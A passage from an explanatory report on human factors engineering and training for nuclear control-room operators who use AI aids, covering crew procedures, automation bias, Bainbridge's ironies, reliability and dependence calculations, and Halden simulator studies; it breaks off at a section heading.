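# Training and human factors engineering for operators who use AI aids in safety-critical control rooms

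## Control rooms, AI aids and the people who supervise them

A small crew of licensed operators runs a nuclear power plant from a control room, watching instruments and alarms around the clock and working the controls. Laboratories and reactor vendors are now developing AI aids for control rooms. An AI aid is software that uses machine learning or a language model to give a person alarms, diagnoses, advice or draft text, while the person decides. Whether an aid makes the plant safer depends on the software, on the crew's training in its use, and on whether the people who build the room apply human factors engineering (HFE), which means designing equipment, tasks, procedures and training around what people can and cannot reliably do. The *Human Factors* page of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, lists control room layout, alarms, lighting, procedures,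 communication and training among the factors that affect nuclear safety.

The operator's job was changing before AI aids arrived. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, explain that operators used to build their expertise by working analogue controls and by hearing and feeling the machinery. In the newest reactor designs, operators will supervise automation through screens and do little by hand in routine running. The psychologists expect long stretches of low engagement, then a sudden spike in demand when something goes wrong, a pattern they say current plants already show.

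### The crew and its procedures

Job titles vary between plants, and those used here come from the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a course text for the agency's inspectors and examiners. Two reactor operators work the main panels. The operator at the controls monitors the panels and makes small adjustments to power, water level and pressure, and plants may restrict that person's phone and internet use. The other operator runs periodic tests and handles tasks that would distract the first. A unit supervisor, who holds a senior operator's licence, commands the unit and directs both operators. The shift manager, called the shift supervisor at some plants, ranks above the unit supervisor and also holds a senior licence. This person is responsible for the safe operation of the whole plant and for declaring an emergency. Non-licensed operators work outside the control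 room, walking the plant to read local gauges and operate equipment. The manual's sample roster for a single running unit has twelve people. Federal rules, as published in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, require at least two senior operators and two operators for such a unit, and allow only licensed operators and supervised trainees to use the controls.

The crew also includes a shift technical advisor, a post that the NRC created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The advisor knows reactor physics and thermodynamics and advises the crew when the plant behaves abnormally, but need not hold an operator's licence and does not command anybody. The advisor is the nearest human counterpart to an AI aid. The post is valuable because the advisor looks at the same plant as the rest of the crew and forms an independent opinion.

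During normal operation, operators mostly monitor, test and keep records. Written procedures govern nearly all the work that is complex, rare or potentially harmful. For the most demanding tasks, the operator keeps the procedure in hand, circles each step before reading it and crosses the circle out once the step is complete. At most plants, a second qualified operator checks nearly every manipulation before it happens. Under the NRC manual, this peer checker must confirm that the first operator is on the right step and expects the right response, not simply agree with whatever the first operator proposes.

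A control room has hundreds of alarms. When one sounds unexpectedly, the operator silences it and reports it to the unit supervisor, who repeats the message back. The operator then takes any immediate action, looks for other alarms that may have arrived at the same moment, and opens the written response for the original alarm. That response includes checking redundant instruments to establish whether the alarm is true. Operators were routinely checking machine warnings against separate evidence decades before anyone proposed a language model for the control room.

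This routine breaks down in a serious upset. After a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown), so many alarms arrive together that the crew suspends the formal response to each, and the operators have to judge which ones are normal for the situation and which point to a failing safety system. They work from emergency procedures, which *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) describes as highly prescriptive. Since the reforms of the 1980s, these procedures have been symptom-oriented, so a falling water level calls for certain actions whether or not anyone knows why it is falling. The unit supervisor gathers the crew for short briefings when conditions allow. An operator who believes the reactor is in danger shuts it down by hand without asking permission first.

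Symptom-oriented procedures let a crew act safely before it knows the cause of a problem, but they still leave much to judgement. The crew must decide whether an instrument reading is correct, which alarms matter, and whether the plant is responding as the procedure assumes. An AI aid could help with any of these decisions. It could also work against the procedures by displaying an early diagnosis, which gives the crew an explanation of the cause before it needs one.

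### Where an AI aid can sit

In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye, chief scientist at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, starts from the control loop, which he defines as every function that directly influences the state of the plant in real time. Human operators are part of that loop.

Automatic control, such as holding the water in a tank at a set level, is central to a control room. Bye cites a case from the chemical industry in which engineers successfully trained a machine-learning agent to do this where a conventional controller would not work. He suggests that such an agent would be acceptable in a nuclear plant if it were confined to a limited set of inputs and outputs. Engineers could then test it for exactly the use they intend, and a back-up safety system could deal with the consequences if it still failed.

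That back-up is the safety loop, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Designers protect it with diverse equipment, analogue back-ups and formal methods of proof, and the industry has been wary of putting even ordinary digital electronics in it. Bye does not think the loop is ready for AI, but he does not rule out designs in which AI runs in parallel with a conventional system and the whole safety claim rests on the conventional one.

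Operators are first involved at the next position, where the AI gives advice inside the control loop. It might filter a flood of alarms, suggest what has gone wrong, or guide the crew through a procedure. Most of Bye's questions about this position concern people. They include whether the aid should offer possible causes for the crew to explore or a final diagnosis, and whether operators will believe wrong advice or ignore correct advice.

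Nuclear plants in 2026 use AI mostly on documents and other offline work, not on plant control. An account by Bye, who manages the international Halden Project, supports this but gives no counts. Engineers use machine learning to judge when equipment needs maintenance, an application the project began researching in the 1990s. They also use language models to search and sort reports of past events. These users are not on watch and have time to think about the software's output.

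An offline tool can easily become an online one. If the document search is connected to a control room screen to advise the crew during an event, Bye would place it inside the loop, with all the requirements that follow, even if its software is unchanged. Offline maintenance work can also affect operation, because a mistake can leave a hidden fault that the crew discovers months later.

AI aids can be sorted by position or by the part of the operator's work they support, which Bye divides into detection, diagnosis, action planning and action. If the water level in a reactor were falling, a detection aid would flag the trend before the ordinary alarm sounds. A diagnosis aid would name a cause, perhaps a leaking pipe. A planning aid would propose the procedure to open, and an action aid would carry out the steps once the operator consents. The later the stage an aid supports, the more of the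 reasoning the operator has to reconstruct in order to disagree with it.

The type of model also matters. A confined machine-learning model turns a fixed set of measurements into a fixed kind of answer, and engineers can, to some extent, validate that the same input yields the same output. Such a model can still be wrong in the same way every time conditions fall outside its training data. A language model accepts almost any question and can produce almost any sentence, including a fluent but false one. Bye observes that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates around one in a million. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but a rough calculation shows the size of the gap. If 6% of answers were wrong and each would do harm unless an operator rejected it, the operator would have to catch all but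 about one in 60,000 of them to bring harmful errors down to one in a million, and nobody checks that reliably. The assumption is harsh, because most wrong answers would be harmless and real plants have protection systems behind the crew. Still, the calculation explains why Bye wants the safety claim to rest on something other than the AI, and an operator's review cannot close the gap alone.

Some research systems combine the two technologies. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an experimental rig with electric heaters and a dashboard where an operator types questions in plain language. Ordinary code calculates quantities such as total power and average heater temperature from the live readings, and the system sends these to a language model along with the question. One sample question asks whether it is safe to increase reactor power.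 The numbers used in the answer are easy to check, but the judgment about safety comes from the language model. Other researchers have begun to benchmark language models on the exam that operators take, as in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026). A good score would be evidence of knowledge, but human applicants must also pass an operating test, under the rules in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, before they can be licensed to operate the controls.

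### The radiologist as a second case

Control-room crews are scarce and simulators are expensive, so experiments with AI aids in nuclear plants are few and small. There is much more evidence from radiology. A radiologist interprets medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and writes a report that another doctor acts on. Some AI aids mark suspicious areas on the image or give it a score. Others produce an AI draft report, a complete text for the radiologist to check, edit and sign. The radiologist who signs the report is responsible for all of it, including any errors left from the draft.

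In both jobs, a trained specialist is responsible, not the software. The aid rarely makes serious errors, so a person can work with it for weeks without seeing one and gets little practice in catching them. Its mistakes also tend to look like its correct output. A draft that overlooks a small tumour reads as smoothly as a correct one, and a wrong diagnosis of a falling water level would be worded like a right one.

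The comparison between operators and radiologists is imperfect, and some of the differences favour the operator while others favour the radiologist. A radiologist usually reads alone, while an operator has a supervisor, a colleague who checks and perhaps a technical advisor. The larger group ought to catch more errors, provided its members do not all form their opinion from the same AI display. A radiologist can return to an unchanged image, but a plant keeps changing while the crew discusses it. Those changes also give the crew feedback. If the crew has treated the wrong fault, the water level keeps falling, whereas a radiologist may learn of a missed cancer a year later or never. Time pressure differs too. An operator in an upset may have minutes for one decision, while a radiologist has a long queue of cases, and each extra minute of checking delays the next patient.

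Procedures may be the largest difference. The alarm response procedure requires the operator to check a redundant instrument, whether or not the operator feels any doubt. A radiologist has habits and professional guidelines but is much freer to decide where to look and for how long, and may well read the draft before studying the image. Radiology can therefore show how experts behave when they have a plausible text and no obligation to look elsewhere, but it is a weaker guide to how often a crew with procedures would make mistakes.

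### Terms for what goes wrong, and for judgement

Automation researchers have standard terms for these problems, and one imagined event can illustrate most of them. The water level in a reactor is falling because a pipe is leaking. An AI aid on the operator's desk gives the cause as a faulty feedwater controller, the device that regulates how much water enters the reactor.

If the operator reads this and stops looking for other causes, that is *automation bias*, which means using an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. If the operator then takes the controller into manual and spends four minutes adjusting it while the leak continues, that is a *commission error*, which means following an aid's wrong advice. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. Here the aid might have filtered out an alarm for rising pressure in the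 containment building, and the crew, seeing a short alarm list, did not think to check that gauge.

*Complacency* means checking an aid less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A crew that compared the filtered alarm list with the full one on every shift in the first month, but has since stopped, is complacent even if the filter has made no mistake yet. The tendency is older than AI. The NRC manual warns that when one faulty alarm keeps sounding, people naturally assume the next horn is the same alarm, and it says operators should check each time that no other alarm has come in with it.

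Operators with *calibrated trust* rely on an aid according to how reliable it is in the case at hand, rather than always trusting or always doubting it. Such an operator might accept the aid's account of a simple pump failure, which it has diagnosed correctly many times, but go straight to the instruments when two faults overlap. Knowing that the aid is 94% accurate on average does not help the operator much in telling these cases apart. Bye cautions that engineers who speak of trust usually mean that the system performs well, which he would call trustworthiness. He notes that a user may trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right.

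*Situation awareness* is knowing the present state of the process, what it means and where it is heading. In the example, it means knowing that the level is low, that more water is leaving the reactor than entering it, and that at this rate the reactor will trip within minutes. HFE might place the readings from the separate level and pressure instruments beside the aid's diagnosis, so that operators can compare them at a glance without walking across the room.

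The usual safeguard for an AI aid is a person who can overrule it, which the European Union's AI Act calls human oversight. Bye asks when anyone can say that such oversight has been achieved, and whether it can exist without human insight. *Meaningful human judgement* is a more demanding idea. It exists when the person can form a view from evidence other than the aid's output, has the time, skill and authority to reject that output, and does reject it when it is wrong. This is a working definition, and no regulator has adopted it as a test.

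Each condition can fail while the others hold. Even a skilled operator lacks separate evidence if the aid has filtered the only alarm list. The crew has too little time if the advice arrives thirty seconds before they must act. Skill can fade in people who only monitor. Bye raises this concern, as do Morrow and Hughes Green. Authority is the condition nuclear plants meet best, at least on paper, because any operator may trip the reactor without asking.

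Bye describes a small example in which all the conditions held. Short of time, he gave his abstract to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and asked it to write the paper. The draft concluded that AI redefines the boundaries of plant operation. After thinking about it, he decided that people must define the boundaries first and then set requirements for the AI, so he discarded the whole draft. He knew the subject, had no alarm to respond to, and was free to decide what his paper said, whereas a crew in the middle of an upset has much less freedom to reject an AI aid's output.

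The last condition, that the person does reject wrong output, is the most open to dispute, because nobody catches every error and the definition doesn't say how many a person must catch. A fair test also has to count how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice, since an operator who rejected everything would catch every error without exercising any judgement. The condition is still needed, because without it a plant could meet the definition just by naming a supervisor on its organisation chart and providing a reject button. To check that the condition is met, someone has to give trained people wrong advice and see whether they reject it.

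## What theory predicts when a person supervises an aid

Long before anyone proposed using language models in control rooms, psychologists doubted that trained people would reliably reject a machine's mistakes. Their theories are about automation in general, so we also need to work out which of their predictions apply to an aid that only advises.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked what work remains for process plant operators once engineers have automated everything they can. Her argument has five premises.

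1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the remainder, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. People cannot watch for rare events. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people lost effective visual attention after about half an hour when very little happened.
3. Skill and knowledge fade without use. Operators lose their timing at the controls, and they find it harder to recall how the plant behaves.
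4. A person who is not controlling the process has no up-to-date picture of it. Operators of manually controlled plants may arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build one.
5. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary running.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with a job that only someone already controlling the plant could do well. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

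Bainbridge's remarks on checking a computer's decisions apply most directly to AI aids. If engineers install a computer because it decides better than people do, the operator cannot verify each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. If the operator and the computer disagree, there is no obvious reason to prefer the operator's judgment. Bainbridge therefore wanted computers to decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator could follow, even if that made them less efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A fluent language model meets both requirements poorly. Bye does not expect users to be able to see how such a model works, but he thinks designers might still get it to give reasons for its conclusions.

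An operator with an advisory aid still works the panels and follows the plant, which weakens the premises about skill and about the up-to-date picture. But Bainbridge also discussed computers that advise. She wrote that operators who follow advice react more slowly and in a less integrated way than operators who work out the sequence themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. An advisory aid therefore puts diagnosis more at risk than manual control.

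Another objection is that automation frees people to think. Bainbridge herself reported a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies. There is also some encouraging evidence from control rooms that replaced analogue panels with screens. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, cite a fall from 49% to 41% in the percentage of incidents attributed to human error, although they add that screens brought new errors, such as losing track of which mode a system is in. The percentage could also have fallen because other causes became more common.

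Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and from reasoning, and did not measure how often the ironies occur. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* using case studies from three domains, which can provide examples but cannot show how common they are. Bainbridge's paper is best read as a list of things to test in a new control room.

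### Which tasks to automate, and how far

Bainbridge wrote mainly about plants where the machine controls and the person takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided the work into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Bye's four stages are similar.

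A designer can set the level of automation separately for each type. At a low level, an alarm aid might sort the full list by urgency, while at a high level it would show only the alarm it ranked first. An aid for choosing actions might offer three procedures, recommend one, or open one unless the operator objects within a minute. The designer then compares the options by their likely effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a bad action could do.

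Later researchers combined type and level into a single "degree of automation". They predicted that a higher degree would improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails, because people have lost situation awareness. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, compares this to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Their group's meta-analysis of 18 studies found the predicted pattern.

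Jamieson and Skraaning, who have long experience with nuclear simulators, do not accept that the pattern holds for expert work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, and that those four show little sign of the predicted trends. They also report that several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale of levels. They could not find guidance in this research on practical questions, such as whether one operator or the whole crew should deal with an automated agent.

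In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, a working replica of a control room driven by a model of the plant. The crews used a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, starting with manual operation. Performance did not get worse with more automation, and measured situation awareness improved.

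In a reply in the same issue of the journal, Wickens and colleagues object mainly that the study did not test a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant stuck, but the procedure system kept working, so the crews never had to cope with a bad instruction from it. They add that the awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

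Both sides have a point, because experiments on students cannot be used to estimate the size of effects in a control room, and a simulator study in which the aid never errs cannot show what happens when it does. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. The important experiment for AI aids, which is still missing, would test control-room operators in a simulator with an aid that sometimes errs.

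### Where attention goes

While the levels framework describes the machine, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) examines the person using it. The paper reviews research on complacency and automation bias together, though most researchers had treated them separately, and explains both largely by attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors, and it occurs in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals.

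A control room operator could stop checking an aid without being lazy. Suppose the water level is falling, and the operator has alarms to read and a supervisor to answer. The aid has been right for months, and checking it means walking to another panel. The operator skips the check, nothing bad happens, and skipping it next time seems more reasonable.

Rarely checking a reliable aid may even be a reasonable use of time. Suppose an aid errs once in 500 uses and a one-minute check always catches the error. Checking every output then takes 500 minutes for each error caught, which is more time than catching the error is worth in many office tasks. In a reactor, a wrong diagnosis can do enough harm to justify far more than 500 minutes of checking. The attentional account also predicts that people check less when they are busy, which in a control room is often when an error would do the most harm.

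Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This is a strong claim, but it is based on the training that researchers had tried by 2010. Practice with a working aid also differs from practice with one that fails.

### When an aid helps

A simple formula connects these theories. Let r be the aid's reliability, meaning the share of cases in which it is right. Let h1 be the person's accuracy when the aid is right, h0 the person's accuracy when it is wrong, and h the person's accuracy with no aid. The aid improves accuracy if

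r × h1 + (1 − r) × h0 > h

and the break-even reliability is (h − h0) / (h1 − h0).

The numbers in this example are invented. An unaided operator diagnoses 90% of faults correctly (h = 0.90). With correct advice this rises to 97% (h1 = 0.97), and with wrong advice it falls to 50% (h0 = 0.50). The break-even reliability is 0.40 / 0.47, or about 0.85. An aid that is right 88% of the time would therefore help, despite being less accurate than the unaided operator, because the operator still diagnoses half the faults correctly when the aid is wrong.

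The table keeps h and h1 the same and changes only how well the operator copes with wrong advice.

| Accuracy when the aid is wrong (h0) | Break-even reliability | Accuracy with an aid that is right 94% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.924 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.942 |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.960 |

In the middle row, the operator and aid together are wrong in 5.8% of cases. Slightly more than half of those mistakes occur in the 6% of cases where the aid is wrong. Raising h0 from 0.50 to 0.80 would remove almost a third of all mistakes, so training people to handle wrong advice can be worthwhile even when wrong advice is rare.

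An aid may do well on common single faults and badly on unusual combinations of faults, which are likely to be more dangerous. Suppose a mistake does ten times as much harm when the aid is wrong as when it is right. In 1,000 cases, an aid that is right 94% of the time prevents about 66 ordinary mistakes but causes 24 serious ones, which do as much harm as 240 ordinary mistakes. The aid therefore does more harm than good, even though it raises average accuracy. Break-even reliability rises from 0.85 to about 0.98, or to about 0.998 if the serious mistakes do a hundred times as much harm.

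The example assumes that the unaided operator would get 90% right in both groups of cases. But a fault that the aid gets wrong may also be harder for the operator, and then the wrong advice does less damage than the formula implies. A fair experiment has to measure people on the same cases with and without the aid, as many reader studies in radiology do.

The formula also leaves out time. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer aiding made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

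The four quantities can also change. If Bainbridge is right, h falls as operators lose practice, so comparing the aid with operators who are already out of practice will overstate its benefit. The lumberjack prediction is that more automation raises h1 and lowers h0. On the attentional account, h0 also falls when people are busy, and probably when the aid becomes more reliable. Suppose an improved aid is right 99% of the time, but operators now catch only 20% of its errors instead of 50%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 94% to 96%. A better aid can therefore be worth having even if it makes operators worse at catching its errors, provided the plant updates the 50% figure in its safety case.

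### Why experience does not teach an aid's failures

An operator may see too few of an aid's errors to learn its weaknesses by working with it. Suppose an operator uses an aid 200 times a year and it makes one error in 500 uses. That is an average of one error every two and a half years. If the errors occur at random, about two operators in three will see none in their first year, and about one in seven will see none in five years.

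An operator who notices only half of these errors will learn from one every five years. If there are five equally common kinds of error, an operator will encounter each kind about once in twelve and a half years, and a software update may replace the errors with new ones before then. A year without errors is also weak evidence that the aid is reliable. The chance of such a year is 67% with this aid and 13% with one that makes five times as many errors.

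Colleagues can pool their experience of the aid through event reports. But Bainbridge points out that people develop knowledge of a plant by using that knowledge and getting feedback, and remember little of what they have only heard in a classroom. The same applies to knowledge of the aid. The alternative is to make the aid fail deliberately. Bye suggests, calling it a wild idea, that a language model could give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. Bainbridge considered something similar for computer control and advised against it, because operators who see the computer fail more often will stop trusting it.

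The disagreement matters less if the bad advice appears only in a simulator, where instructors can insert seeded errors (known wrong outputs used to train or test vigilance) without giving anyone false information about a running plant. Trainees still need to know the aid's real error rate, or they may leave the simulator distrusting an aid that is usually right.

### Why a human check is not an independent barrier

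Safety arguments for AI aids often rely on the aid usually being right and on a person checking it. Multiplying their error rates gives the joint failure rate only if the two make errors independently. With illustrative error rates of 5% for the aid and 1% for the operator, the joint failure rate would then be 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

Multiplying the aid's error probability by the operator's is valid only if the operator is just as likely to make the error when the aid is wrong as when it is right. That is unlikely for an operator who has just read a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The aid and the operator may also fail for the same reason, such as a broken sensor that feeds both the aid and the operator's screen.

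Human reliability analysis, the branch of risk assessment that estimates how likely people are to make safety-relevant errors, has had a method for this since the 1980s. The NRC's handbook NUREG/CR-1278, by Swain and Guttmann, gives formulas for the chance that one task fails after a related task has failed. In the table, p is the operator's ordinary error rate, 0.01, and the last column is the formula's result multiplied by the aid's error rate, 0.05.

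| Dependence | Formula | Operator's error rate when the aid is wrong | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.008 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.025 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Joint failure is about fifty times as likely under high dependence as under independence. With high dependence, the operator misses roughly half of the aid's errors, much as in the break-even example, where the operator's accuracy fell to 50% under wrong advice. Making the operator more careful in general hardly helps, because the joint rate stays at about 0.025 even when p falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Reducing the dependence, for instance by giving the operator separate evidence, helps far more.

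Adding people has a similar limit. Two independent checkers would reduce the joint failure rate to one in 200,000, but if both read the same screen and each is highly dependent on what came before, the rate is still about one in 80.

Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for related human tasks, so applying them to software and a person is an analogy. The analyst also chooses the level of dependence by judgement. The 0.025 figure is therefore not a forecast for any real aid. A measured value of h0 would be better evidence than any of the formulas.

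### Disputes over analysing human-AI teams

Bye asks whether existing methods of human reliability analysis can handle the human part of a human-AI team, and whether analysts can assess the AI alone or must treat the team as one system. He tentatively favours existing methods, because most modern ones start from the person's role, which he thinks is more important than how engineers have built the technology. He accepts that digital automation may create new failure modes, but doubts that AI adds more.

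That seems reasonable for a confined model. It is less convincing for a language model, because the chance of a wrong answer depends partly on the operator's question. An operator who wrongly suspects a faulty controller might ask about controller faults, get a fluent answer that supports the suspicion, and mistake it for independent confirmation. An analyst who assessed the model on standard questions and the operator on standard errors could miss this.

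Xiao and colleagues are more critical of the existing methods. They note that the technique in NUREG/CR-1278 dates from analogue control rooms and offers little insight into how people think. They regard the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, as suitable for digital rooms because it analyses failures of detection, understanding, decision and action, but they object that analysts do this work offline, before or after an event. They propose software that simulates the operator's thinking during operation, estimates the current chance of error, and requires human approval for an AI recommendation when the risk passes a threshold.

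They report that the system could anticipate problems caused by the interface in a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. But a language model helps produce the risk estimates, so the safeguard may share weaknesses with the advice it is meant to restrain. The safeguard also ends with a request for approval from a person who has already seen the recommendation.

Better data would settle more of this than better formulas. The NRC collects data on human performance from experiments with licensed operators at Halden, training scenarios at plants, and laboratory studies of novices. There is much less data for language models. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 human factors papers for Idaho National Laboratory and found that nobody had yet studied how the specific risks of nuclear operation affect trust in these models. Analysts have to choose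 a level of dependence with little evidence, and in the example above, the choice between moderate and high dependence changes the joint failure rate more than threefold.

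## Simulator studies with control-room operators

Researchers can make an aid fail in a simulator and measure how often trained people notice the fault. The Halden Project's main facility for such work is HAMMLAB, a full-scope research simulator in Norway. In *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory in nuclear power* (2023), Hall, Joe and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory date the simulator to 1983 and note that American laboratories have since used it to study US and European crews.

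### A wrong tick in a computerised procedure

A computerised procedure system puts the emergency procedure on a screen and compares plant readings with what each step requires. Halden researchers tested one in the style of the AP1000, a modern pressurised-water reactor. A green tick meant the plant met the requirement, and a red cross meant it did not. They then made the comparison fail, so that the screen sometimes showed a cross when the plant met the requirement and sometimes a tick when it did not.

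*Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) reports that participants noticed when the procedure screen wrongly showed a cross, but not when it wrongly showed a tick. A likely reason is that a cross interrupts the work and gives the crew a reason to check the gauge, whereas a tick lets them move on. For example, if the screen wrongly ticks a step that asks whether cooling water is flowing, an operator who accepts the tick goes on to the next step with no water flowing, and nothing on the procedure screen prompts a second look.

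These participants were non-licensed operators at a training centre. When the researchers repeated the test at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and the problem did not appear. Bye points out that the plant's written rules for how a crew works, known as its conduct of operations, prescribe this approach and that the operators train in it.

This is the most encouraging result in the Halden work, because it suggests that a working rule can protect a crew from an output that is plausible but wrong. But the people, the training and the setting all changed between the two tests, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of experience. Bye gives no participant numbers and describes the behaviour of only one crew in the follow-up.

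Checking everything also takes effort. Bye cites a 2014 study by Kim, Jung and Kim in connection with crews that "shadow" a computerised procedure, following it step by step. The shift supervisor's workload went up, mainly because of the confirmations the system required. Nobody has yet shown that a crew could keep up full checking through a long and confusing accident.

### How the crew works together

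The Halden experiments also measured teamwork, which matters for any aid that offers a diagnosis. Researchers rated each crew's "team cognition", which included whether members consulted one another during technical work, backed one another up, and shared leadership between the supervisor and the reactor operator. They also timed how long each crew took to diagnose the accident. In a textbook scenario, the ratings had no relation to diagnosis time (a correlation of 0.01). In a complex scenario, crews with better teamwork generally diagnosed the problem faster (a correlation of −0.60), and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in diagnosis time.

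A Halden study with American operators illustrates what makes a scenario complex. In a plain rupture of a steam generator tube, where reactor water leaks into the steam system, crews following the emergency procedure get almost directly to the instructions for isolating the damaged generator. In the atypical versions, crews went through several other procedures first, and the guidance did not match the state of the plant. They had to work out for themselves what was happening.

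Crews would be most tempted to use an AI diagnosis in these scenarios. It might help by giving them another possibility to discuss, or it might replace the discussion that helped the better crews. The Halden data cannot show which would happen, because the crews had no such aid.

Shift technical advisors offer a partial comparison with AI aids. In a 2013 study with Swedish operators, having an advisor helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crew's general performance. Bye attributes this to the advisor losing independence by joining in as a team member and taking on tasks from the shift supervisor. The researchers observed that an advisor who watched the crew by video from another room, without talking to anyone, had a better overview. They did not measure this effect, but Bye said in 2020 that an experiment on it would follow. An AI aid could similarly lose its independence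 if the crew directed it through their typed questions.

### What counts as a failure of automation

In the tick experiment the aid itself was wrong, whereas much of the older Halden research concerned plant faults that operators had to handle while automation was running. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning, two long-standing collaborators on the Halden project, reanalysed four simulator experiments run between 1998 and 2009 to see what the older research had established.

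The 2009 experiment used automation most extensively. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% power and monitored it for simple deviations, while operators stepped in when equipment failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so the researchers expected them to lose track of events. A process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop, and the researchers combined these records with measures of awareness and performance, video, simulator logs and interviews. This screening left 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop, compared with 127 in which they stayed in the loop. After experts had examined the 17 cases in detail, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses of performance had not occurred.

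For the 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by counting the automatic devices in each scenario and adding up how long they were active. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. This is a problem for a designer who wants to predict human performance from a plant's level of automation, because that level may be hard even to define in realistic work.

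The other two experiments, from 2002, varied how much of a procedure the computer carried out. In the one at a simulator of the French utility EDF, routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, but automation made no difference to awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The participants, whom the presentation describes in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. If each of them tried all three versions, the published statistics imply that there were only six, too few to conclude much from the absence of an effect.

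Jamieson and Skraaning later disagreed with Wickens and colleagues over the second 2002 experiment, because a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not fully test the lumberjack prediction.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions of failure have been too narrow or too broad, which leaves it unclear which experiments can test a prediction about how people respond to failed automation. Skraaning sets out their classification in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024). An elementary failure is a fault in the automatic system itself, such as a programming error, broken hardware or a lost power supply. In a systemic failure, the automation may run as intended and still cause trouble,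 because a faulty sensor gives it wrong data, two automatic systems work against each other, or it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. Automation can also hide a failed component by compensating for it. Further categories cover breakdowns between people and automation, and human and organisational mistakes.

A simulated aid that goes blank is a poor test of an AI aid because a blank screen is obvious, whereas an aid that reads a broken level sensor gives a confident diagnosis of a plant state that doesn't exist. Critics have objected that some of the list's definitions overlap and do not separate causes from effects, but the list is still useful for writing test scenarios.

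The wider definition only partly answers the objection from Wickens and colleagues. A stuck valve could count as a systemic failure if the procedure system failed to detect it and carried on, or if the system hid the fault from the crew. But a test with such a fault would still not show what operators do when the system gives them a bad instruction. For an aid that mainly gives advice, a bad instruction is the most important kind of failure.

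Halden has since set up experiments on systemic failures. Operators work one at a time at a simulator of a small modular reactor, in scenarios where, for example, automation pursues its own goals without detecting a fault in the plant. The researchers want to measure how these failures affect operators and then test ways to help them. Skraaning described the design in October 2024 without giving results.

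### Students and former operators at the NRC's test facility

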